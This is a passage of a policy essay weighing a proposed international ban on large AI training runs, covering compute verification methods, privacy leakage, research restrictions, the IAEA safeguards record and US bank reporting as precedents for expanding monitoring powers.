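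The formula also assumes that every rerun of a false segment exposes it. If inspectors recognized only half of the false segments they reran, 60 reruns would catch cheating in 5 percent of segments about 78 percent of the time. Honest segments could also fail to match their reruns, because computers don't always produce exactly the same digits when they repeat a large training job. *If you can't trust, then verify* treats exact repetition as something engineers still have to achieve for training, and notes that under typical conditions a rerun would tie up the entire data center.

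Most importantly, the calculation does not cover undeclared chips. Inspectors draw their sample from the logbook, so if a government trains its model at a secret site and keeps honest records everywhere else, f is zero and no number of reruns will detect the training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise notes that checks on chip use work only on monitored chips. Reruns can therefore supplement a registry but not replace it.

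Declared chips could also do undeclared work between the segments. To prevent this, inspectors would compare the time that the declared work needed with the time available, a method that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. For example, 1,000 chips have 24,000 chip-hours a day. If reruns show that the declared work needs only 18,000, the other 6,000 are unexplained, and at that rate less than four months would be enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP. The operator could say that the chips were idle, but inspectors would need a power meter or a similar check to confirm it. Compute accounting requires an operator to explain nearly all of its lawful work, as well as its idle time.

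### A data center that returns only yes or no

Rerunning the work requires the actual code, data and weights, which companies want to hide from competitors and governments want to hide from rivals. The proposed solution is to rerun it in a place that both sides have checked and let only the result out.

Harack and colleagues found that governments could not verify rules on data-center computing today, but probably could after a few years of serious effort (they assume five in their summary table). Their optimism is based on a mutually verified data center that could run checks on private data without disclosing it. For one scheme they consider workable, governments would need such a data center and would also have to build and install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers.

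The finding rests on the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. In that respect it is more robust than it sounds. But it is still an expert forecast, and it depends on money and political will that no government has yet committed. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and say most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote both reports, so the two may differ mostly in emphasis.

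The engineer Naci Cankaya has proposed a way to do without mutually trusted chips, which *If you can't trust, then verify* describes and names the Glass Perimeter. Each side uses its own computers, and the two sets communicate only by light, through optical fibers and splitters with no electronics. It works like this:

1. Data entering or leaving the building passes through a splitter, which sends a copy to the inspectors' computer inside.
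2. That computer turns the traffic into hashes. The operator checks each one before relaying it to the inspectors' home country, so that nobody can smuggle out anything else.
3. The inspectors abroad choose some of the hashes for checking.
4. The operator sends the matching input and weights into a sealed room in the same building, where computers belonging to each side repeat the calculation.
5. The inspectors' computer may send out only a signed message saying whether the output matched and complied with the treaty.

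Cankaya designed this mainly for inference and stresses that many parts still need extensive work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* makes a similar proposal, in which inspectors would accept that a data center was doing nothing else if its hashed traffic matched the declared work. For training, it seems inspectors would also need the chip-hour accounts, because a developer that had already loaded its data could finish a run before sending anything out.

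Other designs replace the sealed room with mathematics. In a zero-knowledge proof, the operator convinces the inspector that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies such proofs for claims of the form "there is some confidential data for which this check succeeds". For a ban, the confidential data would be the logbook, and the check would be that every run in it was below the limit. The proof would not cover work that the operator had left out of the logbook.

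Proofs about large models need a lot of computing, so researchers look for shortcuts. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to a complete record of a calculation, then reveals only the entries the inspector requests. Shortcuts can also create loopholes. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 result that a "hollow" model can pass zero-knowledge proofs of inference with little computing.

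*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that runs in a trusted execution environment, where it can read confidential files and answer an inspector's questions about them. Limiting the number of questions keeps leakage to about 80 bits per session, or roughly ten characters of text. One session a day for a year could release about 3,650 characters, which is less than two pages. That is far too little to steal a model with billions of weights, but one session could reveal the launch date of a product due within three years, which takes only about ten bits. One version of the system also sends some of the files to the company that runs the AI model, so the operator must trust that company.

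Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem with warheads. They can check that a warhead is genuine by comparing it with an authenticated one, but detailed measurements could reveal how it works. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an instrument that counts neutrons only within a few chosen time windows and never records a full spectrum. This is safer than recording everything and promising to delete it. The AI designs don't offer this protection, because someone has to copy all of a data center's traffic or open its records before any filtering happens.

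### What a series of yes answers gives away

Daley replies that even narrow answers can reveal too much if a rival collects them for years. A series of reports confirming only that each run complied can show how often a laboratory does experiments. Records of which chips were available and when they broke down can show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite pictures, power use, hiring, publications and chip deliveries to estimate when the next model is due, or how quickly the country could turn its computing to military use.

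Suppose a laboratory reports 40 training segments most weeks. In March the number rises to 400 and stays there until June, when the laboratory advertises for people to test a new product. The reports contain only these counts and confirmation that the work complied, but anyone who has kept them can guess when the project started and how long it lasted. With a few years of reports, they could also tell whether the laboratory was completing projects faster.

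Better software makes the same records more revealing. An operator therefore has to consider what a rival could infer from the records now, and from stored copies with the systems available in ten years. Daley adds that AI improves detection of banned runs, but the same analysis can also uncover lawful secrets.

He expects this to set off a feedback loop. A government that fears spying shares less data, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. Better analysis can restore some certainty, but it also makes the remaining data more dangerous to share. The inspected government plans for the worst case, while its rival asks for more access. Domestic opponents use the uncertainty to demand stricter standards, which require still more access, so stronger monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach.

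Daley proposes filterability as a safeguard, which means that the inspection method itself must separate out the compliance answer and the inspected side must be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they don't need would not be enough. He also wants a technical body to measure how much each method reveals after repeated questions, and when someone combines its output with other data, and he wants limits on how long inspectors keep records.

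He doubts that this will be enough. Research on minimal disclosure has measured and reduced leakage in six limited tasks, but whether a whole inspection system could do so against a hostile government "remains conjecture". An agreed filter also can't control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources. Joint tests could help if they take place before negotiating positions become fixed. Scientists from several countries spent two decades developing and testing methods for the nuclear test ban, though Daley thinks there isn't that much time for AI.

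The argument is strong, but it applies more to some agreements than to others. Daley's milder rule permits large runs if their owners declare them, so it requires a country to reveal the timing of those runs, which is among its most valuable secrets. A ban would stop those runs, so there would be no race to a larger model whose schedule a rival could discover. The rival could still study smaller runs, commercial use and military inference. It would also already know from the registry how many chips the country had and where, so watching their use would reveal more about pace than about capacity.

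Inspections could be designed to hide some of the remaining information. Inspectors could receive one result each Friday for the whole site, based on the same number of reruns however busy the laboratory had been. They would then not see the rise from 40 segments to 400 in the example above. Cankaya's design already does some of this. His computer hashes fixed slices of traffic, so it doesn't need to reveal where each customer's answer begins and ends. But inspectors could also use the operator's descriptions of its files to choose what to check, and those descriptions would reveal to a rival what kind of work was going on.

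### How much depth the filters remove

Inspectors would learn far less from a working sealed room than from reading company messages. The rival government would not see prompts, code, training data or weights. It would receive only answers and occasional evidence that something had gone wrong, and good scheduling could keep the answers from revealing much about the pace of lawful work. Premise 4 is too strong if it means that checking how chips are used must expose what people do with them.

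It is harder to limit what inspectors learn when an answer is no or an alarm goes off, because someone has to find out why. In the Glass Perimeter, a neutral computer could examine the data in the sealed room, or a team of people could come to do it. Honest operators would sometimes face such an investigation because of a software fault or an incomplete declaration, so a low rate of false alarms protects secrets as well as saving inspectors' time.

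Filters also barely reduce the operator's duties. The operator still has to describe its work, account for idle hours and keep the records needed for a rerun. Under Cankaya's proposal, it also keeps copies of customers' inputs for as long as the agreement requires. A hospital that would otherwise delete its patients' questions might have to store them, and its own government could demand them under domestic law. Sealing the room against the other country would not prevent this.

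Some of this is avoidable. Inspectors can check the size of training runs without judging whether an answer contains dangerous information, although the Glass Perimeter's computers could check for that too. An agreement could limit the checks to confirming the amount and type of computing. Deletion rules could shorten the time operators keep prompts, but inspectors would then have less time to choose samples. Harack and colleagues also advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would reduce the number of secrets a mistake could expose.

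Governments could send inspectors, install cameras and remove fast links within about a year, but the methods that reveal the least still need research, new hardware or joint testing. A narrow ban that began in 2027 would therefore have to rely heavily on human access or physical restrictions. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could also fall back on such measures later if someone found a way to defeat the monitoring of chips, or if they thought this too likely. They might demand to see everything the chips run or, as a last resort, have operators unplug the chips while inspectors from rival states confirm that they are off. Inspectors would learn nothing sensitive from an unplugged chip, but its owner would lose the lawful uses that a narrow ban is supposed to allow.

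## When the ban extends to research and researchers

Counting chips and checking their use can limit how much computing goes into a model, but not how capable a model a developer can train with that computing. In recent years, better training methods have cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If a graduate student published a method that cut it to a tenth in one step, nobody would have broken a ban set at 10^24 FLOP. But a run of 10^23 FLOP, which 29 H100s can finish in 100 days, would then produce a model that used to need 10^24.

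Governments could respond by lowering the threshold and searching for smaller clusters, or by trying to stop people from finding such methods. Premise 5 is that they would have to do the second, so monitoring would spread from machines to people and ideas.

### What MIRI would restrict

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance". ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues list four kinds of restricted research:

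- training methods that would greatly raise the ability of general-purpose AI or cut the computing it needs
- methods for training a model at scattered sites outside monitoring, or for getting around the FLOP limits
- better ways of making AI chips and their parts
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Under the draft treaty, research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would stay unrestricted if it does not advance AI's general abilities. An office of the treaty's technical body would divide restricted work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research, which every member government would have to prevent. Members could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. The office could revise the definitions as conditions change, and the draft leaves room to add approaches other than machine learning.

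The rule on scattered training exists mainly to help governments check the ban. Training a model at fifty linked sites doesn't make it more dangerous than training it at one, but it makes the training much harder to find. Several universities might want to train this way to pool their few chips. Verification here adds a new prohibition to the treaty as well as requiring monitoring.

The rules on chips have a similar origin. Scher and colleagues want to stop research into new ways of making AI chips because inspectors can track chips only while a few factories make them all. They also point out that a data center with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide. But a hospital that reads scans with AI would also benefit from more efficient chips, and it would have to keep using today's designs even though the ban isn't meant to restrict its work.

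The MIRI draft borrows a rule from Cold War missile treaties against hiding things from the other side's satellites. Forbidding a government to hide something is much narrower than forbidding anyone to study a technique that might help to hide it. The wider rule could affect people who work on verification, because a cheater could learn from their research, for example from the disguises that Kimpson used to test his current probe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that verification research, including its own, could guide evaders. Governments would want this work done, but perhaps not published.

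### How inspectors would watch researchers

Under Article IX, officials from the United States and China would interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in neighboring fields. The treaty's technical body could also track where these people work and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 attendees. Tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. The number of people monitored would therefore depend on how the office defined a neighboring field.

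Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* catalogs 28 possible measures. Some would impose little burden. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as the US securities regulator does by paying them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. A company could have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no restricted research is under way. Other measures are much more intrusive, such as monitoring software on work computers, offices that ban personal devices, lie detectors and sting operations. Researchers might also have to register plans in advance and submit results for review before publishing.

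The measures suit different kinds of violator.

| Possible violator | Main ways to catch it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A secret government project | Whistleblowers, spies, inspections of suspected sites | Nobody outside may know that it exists |
| A known AI company | Automated review of code, auditors, monitoring software | Inspectors must be sure they see all the code, and someone may trick the software that reviews it |
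| Academics and small groups | Interviews, published papers, stings | Small experiments leave little trace |

The last difficulty is serious. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that developing about half of the innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than 8 H100s provide. Eight H100s is half of MIRI's registration threshold, and the paper describes clusters this small as effectively undetectable.

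Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster to find out which ones work at scale. Inspectors would already be monitoring the bigger clusters, and they could review the code of every permitted training run there to check that it used only approved methods. A secret team might then find a good idea but be unable to use it on any monitored cluster. This check would not help if the team had a large secret cluster.

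Criminal law would probably do more than any of these measures. Scher's informal guess, which he calls speculative, is that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level once it was illegal, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. If he is roughly right, most of the reduction would not depend on watching individual researchers. But a rival government has most reason to fear a project run by the other government. A domestic law could not reassure China about such a project in the United States, and the measures that intrude most on ordinary researchers, such as monitoring software at law-abiding companies, would do little to reveal it.

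AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves. Monitoring these systems raises fewer moral objections than monitoring people, but software is easy to copy, and small models can run on home computers. Inspectors would also need to know what the systems were working on, so one proposal is to have classifiers read every prompt and answer on monitored chips. Inspectors can check the size of training runs without knowing what customers ask, but they can't enforce a research clause that way, because only the content shows whether a conversation is about chemistry homework or a better training method.

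### MIRI's reasons and safeguards

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defend it as necessary. They worry about steady gains in efficiency, a possible sudden jump, and an entirely different approach to AI that needs far less computing. A chip registry would not protect against that last risk.

They also admit that parts of their plan could serve an authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence (one that does what its makers want) might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They suggest shared international control, narrowly defined powers and openness about how governments use them. The draft also protects whistleblowers from retaliation and gives them a right to asylum. As a model for treating researchers well, they cite a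 center set up in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Providing an income to AI researchers who lost their work might likewise matter more than threatening them.

This defense compares the whole plan with no plan. Someone who doubts the research clause can accept that a halt is better than a race and still ask whether halting only large training runs would be enough. The comparison also persuades only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without intervention.

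### The objection from scientific freedom

The draft would make it illegal to teach or publish certain ideas, and nobody could be sure in advance which ones. A researcher's method for halving the computing needed to train a medical model may work for every other model too. The office that decides whether this is a "significant" improvement could also change the definition later. A cautious university would tell its staff to avoid anything the ban might cover, which would discourage a good deal of lawful work.

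The interviews could also expose researchers to governments they have criticized. Suppose a Chinese researcher has moved to California and criticizes the government in Beijing. Chinese officials could question her about her work. The draft says the researcher's home state may oversee the interview, but this gives her no protection if "home state" means China. Article IX would keep sensitive information confidential as far as possible, but Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, without filtering. This information would be about people, yet its treatment is the opposite of the filterability Daley proposes for data centers.

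Scher warns that without good safeguards, governments could use his measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. American experience suggests that research can be suppressed without malice. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which Scher and colleagues cite as a possible framework, a defense agency can have the patent office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention. The agency's head only has to believe that disclosure would harm national security.

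*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, found that no court had ever reviewed whether one of these orders was justified. The military's patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders in 40 years, but inventors had filed only 29 claims for compensation with the Defense Department since 1945. An inventor with no military connections had to choose between publishing an idea without a patent and applying for one at the risk of losing control of it. The committee found the system "heavily weighted against private inventors". AI researchers outside the large companies could easily end up in the same position, since they would have the fewest lawyers and the least contact with the officials who decided what the ban covered.

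### The hydrogen bomb article

American atomic secrecy goes further than the patent rules. The Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, restricts all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified" because the restriction applies from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that the government did not have to show that it had ever classified the information or that anyone had leaked it.

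In 1979 the magazine The Progressive planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, so the government sued. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told the court that security did not lie in "an oppressive and ineffective system of secrecy and classification".

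In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) blocked a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, an order he believed was the first of its kind in American history. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the weapon takes large industries and skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He reasoned that a later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues argue similarly that even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies restricting research.

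An investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them by mistake. In June Warren (1979) ruled that this error had not made the information public, and he kept the order in place. The government closed the library. It also classified a letter in which physicists pointed a senator to public sources for the secret, and seven newspapers then printed the letter, according to EBSCO's account of the case. The defendants were never allowed to read one of the judge's opinions in their case. The government dropped the case after other newspapers published the secret, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

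The government learned of the article from the editors, so it had not needed to spy on anyone. It has also rarely used the doctrine against private work. Australian scientists developed a laser method of enriching uranium in 1992, and the United States classified it, as FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* describes. Former and serving officials told FAS of only a few other examples, one of them a private company's work on laser fusion in the early 1970s. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), which calls the policy "constitutionally questionable", dates the latest case to 2001. A government can therefore restrict ideas without general surveillance of scientists, if it is willing to miss some violations.

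But atomic secrecy did not have to prevent proliferation by itself, because a country that knew the design still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which inspectors monitored. A ban on large training runs can rely on monitoring chips in the same way. If better methods made large clusters unnecessary, the ban would depend on secrecy alone, and the Progressive case suggests that secrecy would fail. AI methods are also harder to contain, because thousands of people in private companies already know them. A court might be reluctant to treat a paper on efficient training like a bomb design, since Judge Warren's ruling in that case relied on a specific law and on evidence of direct and irreparable harm.

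### When anyone could do it

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers an extreme case for monitoring. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing electricity through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A ban on nuclear physics would fail, because dismissed physicists would guess the reason for it and some would tell others. Even if glass were banned, pieces of it would remain everywhere. Governments would eventually turn to informers, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring, and many cities might be lost anyway.

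Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless three features of the present world change. States have a limited ability to prevent crimes. They have no reliable way to solve global problems together. People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. General protection against such technologies would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and thinks narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories, could give partial protection against particular dangers.

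Much depends on how many people are able to do the damage. If each of N people has a chance p of trying in a given year, and they decide independently,

chance that at least one tries = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each person has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the ban in a given year. Among the 5,000 technical staff of the leading AI companies, the chance that at least one person breaks it is about 0.5 percent a year. Among 10 million people with basic AI skills, it is more than 99.9 percent. Watching a few thousand people might be enough if only the companies' staff could break the ban, but if anyone with basic skills could, a government would have to watch almost all 10 million.

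For AI to fit the second case, someone would have to be able to build a dangerous system with hardware too common to register. That is far from true now. At the speed assumed earlier, a single H100 would need more than 300 years to perform the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that went into DeepSeek-R1. The necessary methods would also have to be widely known, and others would have to be unable to contain the result. A worldwide halt might make containment harder, because it would stop defenders from building stronger systems of their own.

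Enough people would also have to be willing to try. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is a reasonable point about bombs and germs, though Bostrom's argument requires only a few such people. It is weaker for AI if MIRI is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, because someone who built one out of curiosity or for profit would be as dangerous as someone who wanted to do harm. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

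Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly to prevent Bostrom's case. In effect, they argue that watching thousands of specialists now would avoid having to watch everyone later. Bostrom's story about the failed physics ban is less damaging to this plan than it looks, because his physicists had to guess only one simple secret, and a single leak was enough. Progress in AI training comes mostly from many improvements that researchers have to test, so a ban could slow it considerably without keeping every idea secret. A single large breakthrough would be more like the secret in Bostrom's story.

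### Would a ban on scale alone make sense?

A ban with no research clause can work for a time if its drafters leave a margin. Suppose the danger begins at models that would take M times as much computing as the limit, using the methods available when the ban starts. If methods improve r-fold each year, a fixed limit keeps lawful runs below that level for

t = ln M ÷ ln r years

With a hundredfold margin, the limit lasts a little over four years at the recent rate of threefold progress a year, or more than eleven years if the ban slows progress to 1.5-fold a year. With a tenfold margin, it lasts about two years at the faster rate and six at the slower one. Nobody knows the true value of M, and one invention as important as the transformer could use up much of the margin.

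Unregistered clusters also benefit from better methods, so the limit on lawful runs is only part of the problem. A model that would take 16 H100s two years to train today would take them about ten weeks after a tenfold gain in efficiency. At the threefold rate, efficiency would improve that much about two years after the ban began. Governments could let inspectors reject new methods in the large runs they already monitor and leave teaching and publication unrestricted, but owners of hidden clusters could then use whatever researchers published.

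Premise 5 is therefore right about the treaty MIRI wants, which might have to last for decades, but it does not hold for every ban on large training runs. A treaty meant to keep the United States and China level could tolerate better methods, since both would have them. A treaty meant to allow five years for safety research could also leave researchers alone, if its drafters set the limit far enough below the level they feared and agreed in advance on a date to reconsider it.

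## Whether inspection powers keep growing once granted

Premise 6 is that monitoring powers grow once governments have granted them. In May 1997, India's delegate, Mr. Tiwari, warned the IAEA's Board that cases of cheating might become a starting point for needless intrusion. The Board approved the Additional Protocol at the same meeting, so there are now almost three decades of evidence on whether he was right.

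India was criticizing a system it had not joined. According to the IAEA's record, Tiwari said the Protocol should not apply to India because countries like his "by definition had undeclared nuclear activities". India tested nuclear weapons a year later, so it had an obvious interest in weak inspections.

Some countries inside the system had similar worries. Iran's delegate regretted that two countries' violations had shaped the text, and wanted assurance that the IAEA's staff would not use it as a political tool. Egypt's delegate feared the text would widen the gap between countries that accepted inspections and countries that did not. South Korea's delegate approved the text but hoped for fewer routine inspections at low-risk plants in return.

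Tiwari also doubted that the new measures would pay for themselves, as the IAEA had promised, and feared that policing would crowd out the agency's work promoting nuclear technology. Iran's mission in Vienna (July 2026) complained that safeguards took most of the regular budget and left help for developing countries dependent on voluntary contributions. In the IAEA's recent budgets, safeguards received closer to two fifths, which is still more than any other program.

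### Proposals to go beyond the Protocol

About a decade after 1997, specialists were already discussing an "Additional Protocol Plus". DFAT's paper reviews the main proposals. Governments would report trade in dual-use goods and exports they had refused, because a failed purchase can reveal an interest in secret work. Inspectors would get stronger rights to enter undeclared places, shorter notice periods and a right to interview particular people. Countries that enrich uranium, or that the IAEA had caught breaking their agreements, might face stricter rules than other countries.

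This looks like what India had feared, since evidence of cheating prompted many of the proposals. But the paper doubted that the Protocol needed a general overhaul. The main violations since 1997 had been in Libya, Iran and probably Syria, none of which had a Protocol in force, and asking for more might put off countries that had yet to sign. The IAEA's founding statute already allowed interviews, but the agency's staff read that provision narrowly, so the agency was using less power than it had, as it was with special inspections.

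The closest thing to a stricter Protocol was the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran agreed to let inspectors monitor its production of centrifuge rotor tubes for 20 years and its uranium concentrate for 25. Other countries took on no new inspection duties. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran ended the extra access in February 2021.

### Judging a country as a whole

A more important change needed no new treaty. The IAEA used to plan inspections mainly by type of plant, so similar plants received similar treatment wherever they were. It has since moved to planning them country by country. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains the current procedure:

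1. Staff list the routes by which the country could obtain bomb material, such as diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one.
2. They estimate how long each route would take, and class it as near term (up to two years), medium term (two to five) or long term (five or more).
3. They set higher detection goals for routes that are short or that involve sensitive material.
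4. They choose inspections and office work that would meet those goals.

A country with a store of separated plutonium would get frequent checks. A country with one small research reactor and no way to extract plutonium would get far fewer, because it would need years to build the missing plants.

Critics, led by Russia, objected that this gave the staff too much discretion. Two countries with similar plants might be treated differently because of a judgment by staff in Vienna, perhaps informed by a rival government's intelligence. The IAEA's staff had to explain the method to the Board in 2013 and again, at greater length, in 2014. The agency says its latest procedure changes nobody's rights or obligations and that standard methods let it treat countries differently without discriminating.

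By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied that procedure to 45 countries. The expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them, with limited increases for a few. These are the IAEA's own figures, and they count only visits, not how much staff learn at their desks. In 2025 the agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Better technology can deepen monitoring without any government agreeing to a new rule.

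### Rules that stayed put and inspections that fell

The legal powers have hardly changed since 1997. The Protocol is still voluntary for countries that already have a comprehensive agreement, although DFAT called it the established standard in its paper and wanted exporters to refuse nuclear supplies to any country without it. The Board set up a committee in 2005 to advise on stronger safeguards, but the committee made little progress and the Board let it lapse in 2007.

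The amendment procedure partly explains this. Each Protocol is a separate agreement between the IAEA and one government, so the agency would have to negotiate any change in the main text with every government that has one. The lists of reportable activities and equipment are easier to change, because the Board can amend them on the advice of an expert group open to all members. Even so, the equipment list had not kept up. Negotiators had copied it from the second revision of a list kept by exporting countries, the version in use in 1997. By the time of DFAT's paper, the exporters were using the ninth revision.

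By 30 June 2025, 138 countries had both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol in force. Another 47 had a safeguards agreement of some kind but no Protocol. The EU (2026) told the Board in June 2026 that Guinea and Somalia had since brought both into force, which would make 140. When DFAT's paper appeared, the countries with significant nuclear activities that had not signed a Protocol were Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. Brazil and Argentina were able to run nuclear power plants without signing one.

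A country with both agreements can earn the IAEA's "broader conclusion", a finding that its declaration is complete as well as correct and that all its nuclear material is in peaceful use. According to the EU's statement, 75 countries had that finding for 2025, compared with 75 for 2024 and 74 for 2023, and another 63 were still being evaluated for 2025. Giving inspectors more information has not produced quick assurance, which weakens the hope that an AI agreement would settle doubts within months.

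The finding reduces some inspections. If the IAEA is confident that a country has no secret reprocessing plant, inspectors can check its used reactor fuel less often, because nobody there could quickly extract the plutonium. JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency, reports that the IAEA applied these combined arrangements, called integrated safeguards, in 71 of the 75 countries that had the finding for 2024. South Korea's delegate had asked for such a trade in 1997.

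The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications worldwide in 2024 and nearly 3,000 in 2025. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2025, at more than 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That is about ten days per facility. The IAEA says that the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards keep rising, so a steady level of inspection means less attention to each facility. Its new planning method also had to fit within existing resources. A limited budget has probably restrained the agency about as much as any legal text has.

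### Iran since 2025

In Iran, inspection has shrunk to almost nothing while the IAEA's legal powers have stayed the same. Israel attacked the country's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. Iran's ambassador complained in *Statement of H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi before adoption of the resolution* (Najafi, 2026) that the attacks on sites under IAEA safeguards came exactly one day after the agency's Board adopted a resolution against Iran. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation and passed a law setting conditions on it.

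Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors then visited almost all the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones. After a second war began in February 2026, the agency stopped all its field work in Iran. Field work resumed in June with one inspection at the Bushehr power plant, according to the IAEA (2026).

The main worry is Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below weapons grade. The IAEA aims to detect within a month the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, but by November 2026 its inspectors had been unable to check this stock for about 17 months. The IAEA (2026) insists that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but the agency cannot force any country to admit inspectors.

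In September 2026 the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). When the council met in October, Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda but lost. The IAEA's report of 13 November asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards readmitting inspectors. Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr.

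Premise 6 leaves out this possibility. An international inspectorate depends on the consent of the government it inspects, and can lose in a few days the access it took decades to build. The government's ability to withdraw consent gives some protection against growing powers, but withdrawal also removes the assurance that the powers were meant to provide. Any government considering inspections will also know of Najafi's complaint. The complaint does not show that inspectors' information helped the attackers, who could have learned the location of the main plants from public sources. But a country that has accepted inspections and then been bombed will find it harder to persuade its own generals to accept more.

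### Cash reports from American banks

Bank reporting in the United States is closer to what critics of a narrow ban have in mind, because it covers ordinary people and the authorities can punish those who refuse. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 allowed the Treasury to demand reports on large cash transactions, and regulations in the early 1970s set the threshold at $10,000. A bank must file a report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than that in cash in a day, even if nothing looks suspicious.

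By the end of 2025, nobody had raised the general $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions. Prices had risen about 7.5-fold since 1972, so an equivalent threshold would have been roughly $75,000. Inflation therefore widened the rule's coverage every year without a vote. Banks and other businesses filed about 20.8 million currency transaction reports in fiscal 2023, according to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them.

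The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2024 that law enforcement agencies had looked at only about one in twenty of the reports filed over the previous decade. It also calculated that raising the reporting threshold with inflation would have cut filings by about 90 percent. Still, in an earlier survey by the same office, most staff at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used bank reports of some kind in their investigations. An unread report may become useful if its subject later becomes a suspect, but the same reasoning would justify collecting almost any data.

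The duties also became more demanding. Since 1996 banks have had to report suspicious behavior on a standard form, and they may not tell the customer. Banks filed about 62,000 of these reports that year, while businesses of all types filed about 4.6 million in fiscal 2023. Reporting was first used to fight tax evasion and organized crime, and governments later used it against drug money. After the attacks of September 2001, they also used it against terrorism, and Congress extended the duties to more kinds of business.

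When the Supreme Court upheld the cash reporting rules in 1974, Justice Lewis Powell voted with the majority but warned that a significant extension would raise difficult constitutional questions. Two years later the court ruled that customers had no constitutional claim to privacy in their bank's records, which left little to stop an extension. In March 2025 the Treasury, without needing a vote in Congress, used an emergency-style order to lower the reporting threshold to $200 for check cashers and similar businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border. Some businesses won court orders against it, and the Treasury later raised the threshold to $1,000, again without needing a vote.

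### What lets powers grow

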